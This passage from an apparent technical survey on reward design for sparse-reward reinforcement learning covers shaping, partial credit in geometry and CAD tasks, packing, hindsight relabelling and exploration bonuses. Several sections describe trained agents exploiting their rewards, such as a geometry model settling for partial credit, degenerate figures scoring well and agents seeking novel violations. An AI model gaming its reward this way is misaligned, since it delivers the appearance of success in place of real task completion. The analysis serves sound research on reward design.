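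A perfect potential doesn't guarantee success with PPO. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained a PPO agent on a trading game with a known solution, using the exact optimal value function as the shaping potential. The average payoff changed by +1.57 across five seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.00 to 8.14, which is too wide to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Their critics couldn't reliably rank similar actions. A perfect potential doesn't remove that problem, because the critic still has to learn how far the current policy falls short of the optimal one.

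Other results are mixed. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) used the agent's own value estimates as a changing potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that this helped in some environments and hurt in others. In *RECREG* (2026), a study of agents that must obey safety rules, an automatically generated potential made learning slightly less stable and led to a suboptimal policy. Shaping based on cycles did better in the same study.

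### Choosing a potential for the point puzzle

The number of legal cells is easy to compute but has serious flaws as a potential. One is that it doesn't distinguish between first moves, since every first move on an n×n grid leaves n² − 1 legal cells. Opening in the centre of the 3×3 grid therefore gives the same potential as opening anywhere else, although it rules out a perfect configuration.

The shaping reward also favours breaking the rule. After points in the centre and at (0,0), six cells are legal. A third point at (2,2) completes the diagonal, yet all six cells remain legal, so the shaping reward is 0. Every legal move uses up at least one legal cell, so its shaping reward is negative. Setting Φ to zero after any violation would correct this by giving the illegal move a shaping reward of −6.

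Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using an approximation of the optimal expected return as the potential. For an all-or-nothing reward without discounting, the optimal return is 1 if a perfect configuration is still reachable and 0 if it isn't. Opening in the centre would then bring an immediate penalty of 1, and moves that kept a perfect grid possible would bring no penalty. This is the puzzle's equivalent of the shortest-path potential, but computing it exactly means solving the rest of the puzzle after each move.

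A potential that needs less computation could use an upper bound on the final number of points. The bound adds the points already in each row to the legal cells left there, caps each row at two, and sums over the rows. In the episode that opened in the centre, the bound stays at 6 for the first two placements. After the third, the points (1,1), (0,0) and (0,1) leave only one legal cell, (1,2), in the empty top row (y = 2), so the bound falls to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. This drop comes too late to flag the fatal first move, but it shows the dead end three placements before the forced violation.

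Search could give a better estimate. *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban* (2021) studied potentials derived from a search in a box-pushing puzzle, where a bad push can also make the goal unreachable. In the point puzzle, a greedy search like PatternBoost's could complete the current grid and count the points it places. But that would require a search after nearly every placement, or close to 10 million searches in a training run as long as Ramanathan and colleagues'.

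## Partial credit for constraints met

Partial credit rewards the agent for each constraint its answer meets, so an answer that meets most of them earns more than one that meets few. In contrast, adding potential-based shaping to an all-or-nothing reward still leaves every failed episode with the same total, however close it came to success. With partial credit, though, an agent can sometimes collect most of the credit without ever solving the problem.

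### Grading geometry with a solver

In *Internalizing Geometric Law*, Cabral, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested several forms of partial credit on language models that solve geometry problems. The model reads a description of a figure, such as a pentagon with a circle that touches all its sides. It writes a Python program that outputs exact coordinates for every point and a radius for every circle. The program may use ordinary numerical libraries, but not PyGeoX, the solver that checks the answer.

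PyGeoX computes a residual $r_i$ for each constraint. The residual is zero if the answer meets the constraint and grows with the size of the error. For example, if a point should lie on a line, the residual is the point's distance from the line. An answer counts as correct if the squares of all its residuals add up to less than 0.001. If only one residual is nonzero, it must be below about 0.032.

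The team generated problems at three difficulty levels, with about 8, 10 and 16 constraints per problem. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on about 10,000 medium problems, sampling eight answers to each. They then tested it on 100 new problems per level and on PyGeoX-Wild, a set of 86 problems adapted from a middle-school benchmark.

### Three ways to combine the residuals

GRPO needs a single number for each answer, so someone has to decide how to combine the residuals. The binary reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. A reward based on the total error adds up the squared residuals and shrinks as the sum grows:

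$$R_{\text{total}} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{10}\sum_i r_i^2\Big)$$

Geometry solvers commonly minimise a sum of squared errors, so this is a natural first choice. Cabral and colleagues propose scoring each constraint separately and adding up the scores. Averaged over C constraints, this gives

$$R_{\text{each}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{-r_i/0.1}.$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so one badly broken constraint can cost at most 1/C of the reward. Consider a figure with eight constraints:

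| Answer | Binary | Total error | Per constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight met exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seven met, one off by 10 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.875 |
| One met, seven off by 10 | 0 | about 0 | 0.125 |
| All eight off by 0.3 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

In the second row, a single large error removes nearly all of the total-error reward, although the rest of the figure is perfect. In the last row, a figure that meets none of its constraints still gets 0.93 from the same reward because all its errors are small.

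The per-constraint reward is also insensitive to some improvements. Reducing one residual from 10 to 1 raises its term by only 0.00005, so the agent gets almost no reward for progress until the constraint is nearly met. If that were the only error, the same reduction would raise the total-error reward from 0.00005 to 0.90.

The full reward in the study adds two further parts to the per-constraint credit:

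$$R = 6\,R_{\text{each}} + 4\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \min(4,\ \text{number of degenerate parts})$$

The second term is a bonus for a fully correct answer. The third penalises degenerate figures, such as a polygon whose corners are all at the same point. A correct, non-degenerate answer earns 10, and the answer that meets seven of the eight constraints earns 5.25.

### Partial credit alone made hard problems harder

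The table gives the share of problems each model solved in one attempt after GRPO training. "Additions" means the success bonus and the degeneracy penalty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Binary | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Per constraint | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Total error | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Per constraint, with additions | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
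| Total error, with additions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

On the hard problems, each kind of partial credit, used alone, roughly halved the model's success rate, while the binary reward nearly doubled it. Per-constraint credit beat the binary reward on these problems only after the researchers combined it with a test of full correctness. With the same additions, total-error credit only brought the success rate back to its starting level.

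The size of partial credit's advantage over the binary reward is much less certain. The difference between 0.41 and 0.35 is six problems out of 100. If the two models' results were independent, equally good models would differ by at least that much in more than a third of such comparisons. The model trained with the binary reward solved one more problem than the other on both the easy and the medium sets. Over all 386 test problems, the two models solved about 210 and 200.

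Cabral and colleagues also trained only one model per reward, all with random seed 42, so the results don't show how much a second run would differ. The gap between 0.35 and 0.09 is too large to explain by the choice of test problems, but it could partly reflect an unlucky training run.

The bonus and the degeneracy penalty always appear together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The binary reward has neither, so the difference between 0.35 and 0.41 could come from either or both.

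A cap on rewards may also have hurt the per-constraint reward when it was used alone. According to the study's appendix, this reward was a plain sum, not divided by C, and training capped every reward at 10. If the code worked that way, an answer that met 10 of 12 constraints earned as much as a perfect one. The medium training problems average about 10 constraints, so on many of them the cap could have removed any reward for fixing the last errors. The cap can't explain the equally poor result for total-error credit, which never exceeds 1.

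The same rewards had different effects when the model learned by imitation. Cabral and colleagues collected 15,666 worked answers from a larger model and trained Qwen3-8B to copy them, giving more weight to answers with higher rewards. On the hard problems, the model scored 0.23 with per-constraint credit alone, the same as with the binary reward, and 0.32 with the additions. A model that imitates a fixed set of answers can't search for new ways to collect partial credit, which may be why the credit did no harm here.

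The imitation results also suggest that the starting model matters. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved almost none of these problems before training, and no reward brought their hard solve rate above 0.02. These experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, but they don't support the idea that partial credit can make up for a very weak starting policy.

### Reward size and reward differences

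Cabral and colleagues attribute the weakness of total-error credit to what they call outlier gradient masking. The policy gradient multiplies each update by the reward, so if one large residual drives the reward to nearly zero, the model learns almost nothing from the parts it got right.

A theorem about random answers supports this. Suppose each of C residuals is equally likely to take any value from 0 to M, and let ε be a small fixed threshold. As C grows, the chance that the total-error reward exceeds ε falls to 0, because all the residuals would have to be small at once. The chance that the sum of the per-constraint terms exceeds ε rises to 1, because each extra constraint adds a little on average.

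The second half depends on summing the terms rather than averaging them. If residuals range from 0 to 10, each term averages about 0.01. The sum grows with the number of constraints and eventually passes any fixed threshold, but the average settles near 0.01. The composite reward multiplies the average by 6, so its partial credit settles near 0.06. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds for this reward only at thresholds below about 0.06.

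A more serious problem is that a reward can be far from zero and still be useless for learning. If every answer in a group earned 0.5, GRPO would learn nothing, because it learns only from differences in reward within a group.

Small rewards are also less of a problem for GRPO than the masking argument implies. Suppose one answer in a group of eight has one constraint off by 10, and the other seven answers have two constraints off by 10 each. Their total-error rewards are about 0.00005 and 0.000000002. After normalisation, the better answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned 1 and the others 0. However, many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which would shrink the advantage when rewards differ by so little.

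Total-error credit may do more harm through how it ranks answers. An answer that meets 15 of 16 constraints and misses the last by 10 earns 0.00005, while one that misses all 16 by 1 earns 0.20, so GRPO pushes the model towards the answer that meets none. Per-constraint credit reverses the ranking, with scores of 0.94 and 0.00005. This difference in ranking would fit the results at least as well as masking does.

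In Cabral and colleagues' study, reward size was a poor guide to how well training worked. They scored 3,893 partly correct answers with each reward. Per-constraint credit put 97% of the answers between 0.1 and 0.9, the range the researchers call useful, compared with 19% for total-error credit and none for the binary reward. Yet training with the binary reward led to a hard solve rate of 0.35, compared with 0.09 for per-constraint credit alone. The answers also came from many different problems, so the spread of their scores is weak evidence of how much scores differ among eight answers to the same problem.

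### Settling for 14 constraints out of 16

Cabral and colleagues suggest that partial credit alone fails because the reward levels off near the top. An answer that meets 14 of 16 constraints earns 87.5% of the credit, so fixing the last two adds little reward. Under GRPO, the size of that gap matters less than the rewards of the other answers in the group. If seven answers meet 14 constraints and one meets all 16, normalisation scales up the gap and the perfect answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as under a binary reward.

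Problems arise when some answers are much worse than the others. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight answers, where one meets all 16 constraints, four meet 14 and three meet only 4. In this example, every unmet constraint is far enough off to earn no credit, and no figure is degenerate.

| Answers | Binary | Per constraint | Per constraint, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meets 16 | +2.65 | +1.08 | +2.04 |
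| Four meet 14 | −0.38 each | +0.69 each | +0.30 each |
| Three meet 4 | −0.38 each | −1.28 each | −1.08 each |

With partial credit alone, the four near misses get a combined push of 2.76, while the perfect answer gets 1.08. Training therefore makes the near misses more likely, even though one answer solved the problem. The bonus lowers the near misses' combined push to about 1.19 and raises the perfect answer's to 2.04.

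A success bonus does this only if the group contains a success. Otherwise the advantages are the same as under partial credit alone, and the model learns to produce near misses. Successes were common enough in this study because Qwen3-8B already solved 37% of medium problems before training. If it had solved every problem at that rate, 97% of groups of eight would have contained both right and wrong answers. The problems varied in difficulty, so the true share was lower.

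In one published example, a trained model settled for partial credit. The figure includes a circle with a regular pentagon inside it and a square around it, and a certain diagonal of the pentagon must be perpendicular to a diagonal of the square. The model placed one corner of the pentagon at the rightmost point of the circle and found that the diagonal then had the wrong slope. It moved another corner out of place, noting that this "deviates from a standard regular pentagon vertex", and earned 4.71 out of 10. Rotating the whole pentagon by 27 degrees would have met both constraints.

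Degenerate figures are a different way to exploit the reward. If every point has the same coordinates, any three points are collinear and any one is the midpoint of any two others. The penalty lowers the reward for such figures, but they can still earn more than a non-degenerate figure that misses a few constraints. A figure that meets every constraint with four degenerate parts earns 6 + 4 − 4 = 6, while a non-degenerate figure that meets 14 of 16 constraints earns 5.25. The stated definition of a solved problem depends only on the residuals, so a degenerate figure could also count as solved.

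The no-three-in-line puzzle has its own degenerate answer, an empty grid, which Ramanathan and colleagues ruled out by requiring 2n points. Another problem is that the share of constraints met can differ very little between grids with many violations and grids with few. Random placement completes only about 37 of the 6,992 forbidden triples on an 11×11 grid, so a random grid would score 99.5%, while a grid with one violation would score 99.99%. Counting violations directly, as the study's −10 penalty nearly does, separates the two grids much more clearly.

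Their reward already combined graded feedback with a success bonus, much like the best reward for PyGeoX. The bonus made up 82% of a perfect episode's return, compared with 40% for PyGeoX. The agent still failed at 11×11, so combining partial credit with a success bonus isn't enough by itself. If the agent never produced a perfect 11×11 grid during training, the bonus never affected an update.

### Keeping wrong answers below right ones

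In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe HERO, a method for grading answers without scoring a wrong one above a right one. A program first marks each answer to a mathematics problem as right or wrong. A reward model, a neural network trained to judge quality, then scores the answers, and HERO rescales these scores separately for right and wrong answers. With one of the settings they tried, wrong answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and right answers score between 0.95 and 1.05 if their range is equally wide.

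They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems whose answers were easy to check. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks that a program can mark reliably and on two that it can't.

| Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

In a further test, Tao and colleagues kept a flat reward for right answers and graded only the wrong ones. This raised the score from 59.4 to 61.4 on problems that were easy to check and from 62.2 to 68.4 on harder ones. Most of the benefit apparently came from distinguishing between failures, which an agent also needs when it rarely succeeds. They report that simply blending the right-or-wrong signal with the graded one made training unstable.

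Some of HERO's advantage comes from correcting a checker's mistakes, and that part wouldn't carry over to a geometric puzzle. Rule-based checkers for mathematics reject many right answers written in an unexpected form. The best one the team tested recognised only 68% of right answers on a set of difficult cases. A reward model can restore some of the missing credit, but a collinearity test has no such mistakes to correct.

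The narrow reward range for wrong answers also gives less protection than it seems to. In a group with no right answers, standard GRPO divides by the small standard deviation and scales the differences back up to full size, so the reward model determines the whole update. The team's reward model was unreliable at the most lenient threshold tested, where it accepted 92% of right answers but also 46% of wrong ones.

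The value of partial credit may also depend on the model. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), language models had to put the parts of a document back in order. Rewarding only exact matches worked about as well as partial credit for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct but much worse for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. The paper suggests this was because rare positive rewards made training unstable.

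### Constraints in engineering sketches

Partial credit has been more successful in computer-aided design. An engineer's sketch consists of points, lines and curves, and constraints such as "parallel" or "20 mm long" determine how it changes when someone edits a dimension. In a fully constrained sketch, no part can move unintentionally. In *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025), Casey, Zhang and colleagues trained a model at Autodesk to choose the constraints for a given sketch.

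Their reward is the percentage of curves that are fully constrained plus the percentage of points that are, minus a penalty if the solver has to shift the drawing noticeably. A sketch with contradictory or redundant constraints gets only a penalty, with no partial credit. The solver also identifies which individual constraints cause the problem, and training penalises those directly.

| Training method | Fully constrained | Stable | Meets every condition |
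|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34% | 92% | 33% |
| ReMax | 80% | 76% | 63% |
| GRPO | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| RLOO | 93% | 89% | 84% |

Before fine-tuning, the base model fully constrained only 8.9% of sketches. RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, compares each answer with the average of the others, while ReMax compares it with the model's most probable answer. All three methods greatly improved the quantity that earned credit but made the drawings less stable. This was clearest with ReMax, where nearly a quarter of the sketches shifted out of place despite the penalty.

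This reward has no separate bonus for full success, unlike the best one for PyGeoX. It may have worked anyway because training began from a model that already succeeded a third of the time, and because an extra constraint often pins down one more part without undoing the others. The main experiments compare training methods under the same reward design, so they don't show how well a binary reward would have done.

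The RLOO-trained model's success rate rose only from 84% with one attempt to 85% with eight. The rate for Expert Iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own best answers, rose from 64% to 73%. RLOO scored higher in both cases, but its eight attempts at a sketch usually all succeeded or all failed. That would be a drawback on a puzzle like no-three-in-line, where one success is enough, so varied attempts are more useful than consistent ones.

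### Packing problems

A graded reward is safest when its total matches the real objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning on Item-Compatibility Graphs for One-Dimensional Bin Packing* (2026) describes a PPO agent that packs items into as few bins as possible. The agent repeatedly merges two groups of items and receives +1 for each merge. Each merge saves one bin, so the total reward equals the number of bins saved, which is what the agent should maximise. Giving the same total only at the end was never better, and on one set of 60-item problems it raised the average number of bins from 22.65 to 22.80.

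An extra reward for merging heavy groups hurt performance much more. The number of optimal packings fell from 729 to 342, and the average gap was 3.81%, worse than the 2.66% for first-fit decreasing, a simple packing rule. The extra reward helped on only one family of problems, where tight early merges were useful.

The paper calls this extra reward potential-based, but the formula given doesn't have the usual guarantee. For groups with loads $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ and a bin capacity of C, it is proportional to

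$$\frac{2\ell_i\ell_j}{C^2} = \frac{(\ell_i+\ell_j)^2-\ell_i^2-\ell_j^2}{C^2}.$$

This is the increase in the sum of squared loads. The formula doesn't reset that sum to zero at the end, so the total reward depends on the final packing. Loads of 10 and 2 give a higher total reward than loads of 6 and 6, although both packings use two bins.

The effect can also be small. In *Geometry-Aware Reinforcement Learning for 2D Irregular Nesting* (2026), an agent packs irregular shapes to minimize wasted space. Replacing a reward for every change in occupancy with a reward for each new high in occupancy lowered the final occupancy from 81.18% to 80.63%.

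In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) had language models improve programs that fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps. The goal was to make the sum of the radii as large as possible. A valid packing earns that sum as its reward. Any invalid packing earns −0.1, no matter how much the circles overlap, so the model gets no partial credit for a nearly valid packing.

Reinforcement learning considerably helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which reached an average of 2.350 over three seeds after 200 training steps. Without reinforcement learning, the same system averaged 2.099 after 600 steps. With an 8-billion-parameter model, both versions came within 0.0001 of the best known value, 2.635983, so there was little room for improvement.

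Wang and colleagues tested different reward shapes on another problem, lowering a bound in an autocorrelation inequality. They mapped each score to a range from 0 to 1 and raised it to a power, with higher powers favouring scores near the record. For the small model, a power of 3 gave an average bound of 1.654, compared with 1.641 for a power of 1 with a narrower range. Training without reinforcement learning gave 1.677. The steeper reward suited the larger model because it quickly came close to the record, while the small model never did and so received little of the added reward for scores in that region.

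They also rewarded the small model merely for submitting a properly formatted change to the program. The average bound was 1.678, no better than without reinforcement learning, and the best result was worse. Credit for a condition that is necessary but easy to meet gave the model no reason to improve its solutions.

A circle packing is easier to repair than a flawed point grid. Wang and colleagues allowed overlaps of up to one millionth during their search and later removed them by shrinking every circle slightly. A grid with three points in a line has no equivalent fix, because moving a point by one cell can put it on several other lines.

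### Learning from a failure without paying for it

A near miss can be useful for training even if it receives no reward. In *REVES*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise its answers several times. They kept the attempts that eventually succeeded and turned the earlier wrong answers into new training problems in which the model had to correct the mistake. Training rewards the repair, so it doesn't encourage near misses for their own sake. The method enabled a model with 4 billion parameters to match the best known circle packing. It also improved results on n-queens, a puzzle about placing chess queens so that none attacks another, although the models tested there had trained only on mathematics and code.

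The method still needs some initial successes, because it keeps only the sequences of revisions that end in a correct answer. It could use an 11×11 grid with one violation only if the agent could sometimes repair the violation.

The older method introduced in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) doesn't have this requirement. In the paper's example, an agent flips one bit at a time in a row of n bits to match a target row, and it receives −1 at every step until it succeeds. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent almost never receives any other reward. After each failure, the method stores the episode a second time with the row the agent reached as the target, so that the copy counts as a success.

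A standard Q-learning agent with a neural network solved the task for up to 13 bits, or up to 50 with relabelled targets. Andrychowicz and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated robot arm that had to push, slide or lift objects to a target position. The method did better with binary rewards than with shaped ones, which they took as a sign that it is hard to design a shaped reward that doesn't compromise on actual success.

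"Hindsight Experience Replay" notes that partial credit would also solve the bit-flipping task if the agent received more reward for having fewer wrong bits. This works because the agent can fix each bit without disturbing the others. On a point grid, fixing one line may break another, so the number of violations may have to rise before it can reach zero.

Hindsight relabelling could be adapted to the puzzle by giving the agent a target number of valid points. An episode that aimed for 22 and ended with 21 could then be relabelled as a success at the goal of 21. But PPO couldn't use the relabelled episodes directly. It learns from actions that its current policy chose for the current goal, and an agent aiming for 21 points might have chosen different ones. The robot experiments used DDPG, which can learn from actions chosen by another policy or for another goal.

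## Exploration bonuses and intrinsic motivation

An agent that has never solved a puzzle has no successes to learn from, and partial credit may teach it only to produce near misses. An exploration bonus pays the agent for trying something new, whether or not it works, in the hope that one of the attempts will earn the real reward. The agent trains on the total

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, b,$$

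where b is the bonus and β its weight. Researchers also call b an intrinsic reward, because it depends on the agent's own experience and not on the task. It can differ between episodes that all earn 0, so it gives the policy gradient a direction even before the first success. Whether that direction is useful depends on what counts as new.

### Four kinds of bonus

The simplest is the entropy bonus, which favours policies that spread their probability over many actions:

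$$b = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Ramanathan and colleagues already used an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, so their agent failed at 11×11 despite a mild form of the remedy they later suggested. A weight this small preserves variety only between moves that are almost equally good. In a one-step problem, the best policy under an entropy bonus gives each action a probability proportional to exp(reward/β), where β is the bonus's weight. At β = 0.01, an action worth 0.01 more than another is 2.7 times as likely, and an action worth 1 more is about 10⁴³ times as likely. On the grid, one extra violating placement lowers the reward by 11. The bonus also doesn't depend on how often the agent has tried a move, so an agent that chooses evenly between two moves gets the same bonus after 100,000 tries as after one.

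A count-based bonus does have a memory. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, a common choice is

$$b = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

which gives 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. When there are too many states to count, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces N with a pseudo-count. A density model estimates how probable a state is, given everything the agent has seen. If that estimate is ρ now and would be ρ′ after one more visit, the pseudo-count is

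$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

An estimate that rises from 1% to 1.1% gives a pseudo-count of about 9.9 and a bonus of 0.32. A state the agent has never visited can still have a high pseudo-count if it resembles states the agent has visited often.

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes the coin-flipping network, which estimates the count bonus with less compute. Each time a state occurs, the method draws a list of random +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict the list from the state. The best prediction is the average of all the lists drawn for that state. After n visits, the squared entries of that average are about 1/n, so taking the square root recovers the bonus.

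Prediction-error curiosity pays for surprise. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) trains a model to predict features φ of the next state from the current state and the action, and uses the error as the bonus:

$$b = \big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

An agent with this bonus can get stuck in front of anything random, such as a television showing static, because it can never learn to predict the next image. In the point puzzle, prediction is too easy. Placing a point fills the chosen cell and changes nothing else, so a model can learn to predict the result of every move without learning anything about lines. The bonus would then be close to zero everywhere.

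Random network distillation (RND) avoids the television problem by choosing a different thing to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a network f whose random weights never change. They train a second network to copy its output on the states the agent visits:

$$b = \big\|\hat f(s)-f(s)\big\|^2$$

The error tends to be small for states similar to those the agent has already seen and large for unfamiliar ones. Since f always gives the same output for the same state, randomness in the environment doesn't keep the error high.

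### Almost every 11×11 grid is new

An 11×11 grid has 2¹²¹ states, or about 2.7 × 10³⁶. Episodes that end at 22 points can reach only about 10²⁴ of them, which is still far too many for an agent to visit each one twice. The table is for an agent that picks empty cells at random for 454,545 episodes, or about 10 million placements. The last column shows the average count bonus the agent would receive at the end of training.

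| Points placed | Possible grids | Visits per grid | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 3,757 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 7,260 | 63 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 287,980 | 1.6 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 8.5 million | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 199 million | 0.002 | 1.00 |

From the fourth placement on, the agent gets a bonus of almost 1 whatever it does. Over 19 placements, this adds about 19 to the total reward of every episode, so the bonus doesn't help the agent learn which actions are better.

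A count bonus would have more effect on an agent that keeps repeating itself. Suppose β = 1 and the 11×11 agent has produced the same flawed grid 10,000 times, so each step along that path earns a bonus of only 0.01. If the agent chooses a different cell for its 12th point, the resulting grid and the ten that follow are all new. Together they earn a bonus of about 11, the same size as the penalty for one more violating placement, so the bonus could push the agent away from its near miss. But nearly all of the other 10²⁴ grids are equally new, so the bonus doesn't indicate which of them to try.

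Count-based bonuses work much better on the chain of states that Agarwal and colleagues use to prove that the gradient can vanish. On a chain of 24 states, an agent soon visits the near end many times and only the far end remains new, so seeking new states also moves it toward the goal.

A problem similar to the grid problem occurred on the Atari game Q\*bert. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reports that the levels changed too abruptly for the prediction model to adapt. Nearly every state earned about the same bonus, and the agent's score fell. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) similarly argues that states differ so little in novelty early in training that adding random noise to the rewards can work about as well as a novelty bonus.

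### Which features to count

A designer could count some feature that many grids share instead of counting whole grids. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) mentions an earlier method that stored approximate counts over features in hash tables. Choosing the feature is difficult for the point puzzle.

Counting rotated and reflected grids as the same state reduces the number of states by a factor of at most eight. At the end of training, about 65% of the four-point grids and 98% of the five-point grids that a random agent reached would still be new. Using symmetry therefore delays the problem by roughly one placement.

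In a valid grid with k points, every pair of points defines its own line, so there are always k(k−1)/2 occupied lines. Simply counting these lines seems more relevant, but it can't distinguish between valid grids with the same number of points. The number of cells the lines block does vary between such grids.

Row and column counts are more informative at first, because a perfect grid needs exactly two points in each row and column. A bonus for unfamiliar counts might lead the agent towards balanced grids, which meet this condition. But only about one balanced 11×11 grid in 140 billion is perfect. Once the agent often produced balanced grids, the bonus would no longer help it choose between them, because they all have the same counts.

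Another option is to count combinations of points placed and legal cells left. There are at most 2,662 combinations, few enough to recur often and make the counts informative. A grid with 18 points and several legal cells would be rare, and a large bonus for reaching it would be appropriate. But the ten-point arrangement that blocks all the remaining cells of an 11×11 grid would also be rare and receive a large bonus, even though it is among the worst positions the agent could reach. A novelty bonus rewards unusually bad positions as much as unusually good ones. A feature that favours only good positions, such as a high number of legal cells, does not measure novelty and works more like the potentials used in reward shaping.

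### Novel violations

A bonus can also reward new ways of breaking the rule, because completing a forbidden triple for the first time produces a grid the agent has never seen. As the agent learns to avoid lines, violations become rarer, so the bonus for them rises.

Burda and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that such dangerous situations remained novel because they were hard to reach and survive.

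On the grid, the penalty would limit this behaviour as long as the bonus was small. With β = 1, a single new violation gains the agent at most 1 and loses it 11. With an all-or-nothing reward and no penalty, nothing would offset the bonus. A designer could give the bonus only while the grid is valid, so that the agent explores different valid grids instead of different mistakes. The bonus would still reward reaching dead ends, because they are valid positions.

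### Early successes on video games

*Montezuma's Revenge* was long the standard test for exploration methods. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Burda and colleagues added RND to PPO and trained it on almost two billion frames. They gave the agent separate critics for the game score and the exploration bonus. The bonus return continued past the end of a game, so dying didn't cut off the value of future discoveries.

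The table gives average final scores on six games with sparse rewards. "Curiosity" is a bonus for errors in predicting the next state.

| Game | PPO | PPO + curiosity | PPO + RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
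| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND greatly improved the score on three games and made little difference on the others. On *Pitfall!*, no method found any positive reward. The curiosity agent did badly on *Montezuma's Revenge* because it moved back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so the agent could never predict exactly when it would cross the boundary.

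Even the hard games are much easier to explore than the point puzzle. A random agent finds the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge* once every few hundred thousand steps, but it would need about 7 × 10²⁰ episodes to find a perfect configuration on an 11×11 grid.

Burda and colleagues also describe a failure that resembles a dead end. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the last room is behind two of the doors. To reach it, the agent has to leave two easier doors closed, although opening them would earn an immediate reward. RND gave too little incentive to save the keys, so the agent rarely reached the last room. They conclude that the bonus handles the consequences of short-term decisions but not coordinated choices over a long period. Placing 22 points so that the last one still fits requires such coordinated choices.

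### A wider test of the same bonuses

Researchers had usually tuned their bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so it was unclear how well the results carried over to other games. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested four bonuses under the same conditions: curiosity, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count. They added each bonus to Rainbow, an agent that learns the value of actions, and compared the result with Rainbow using ε-greedy exploration, which occasionally takes a random action.

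On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. On the six other hard-exploration games, they did no better than ε-greedy, and on *Gravitar* they did worse. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt about as much on others. Retuning two of the bonuses on five easier games didn't change this. Extending training from 200 million to a billion frames didn't make the bonuses more useful on the hard games either.

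The best weight β ranged from 0.00005 for RND to 0.1 for one of the pseudo-counts, so choosing it takes at least as much care as choosing a penalty.

These results don't transfer directly to PPO. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may need bonuses less because it stores past experience and can replay a rare, important event many times. PPO discards its experience after each round of updates, so a rare success has less chance to influence training. Their study is still a good reason not to expect a bonus that works on one task to work on another.

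*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) also found that the benefit of a bonus depends on the task. Agents never reached lasting success on MysteryPath without a bonus, but did so reliably with one. On a memory task, the NovelD bonus cut the training one network needed from 12.6 million steps to 0.7 million. On a third task, bonuses had no effect. An agent whose network had no memory also gained little, because it couldn't retain what it discovered. For a similar reason, a bonus is unlikely to help the network in the grid experiment if that network can't represent lines.

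### Bonuses for language models with right-or-wrong rewards

Language models that solve mathematics problems usually train on a binary reward, so they are a more direct test of whether bonuses can make up for that kind of reward. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that GRPO without a bonus made their models repeat the same few answers, even on problems they had not yet solved. By the end of training, the models had solved fewer of the training problems than the untrained models did with the same number of attempts.

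They then added a count bonus based only on the final answer:

$$b(x,a)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right)$$

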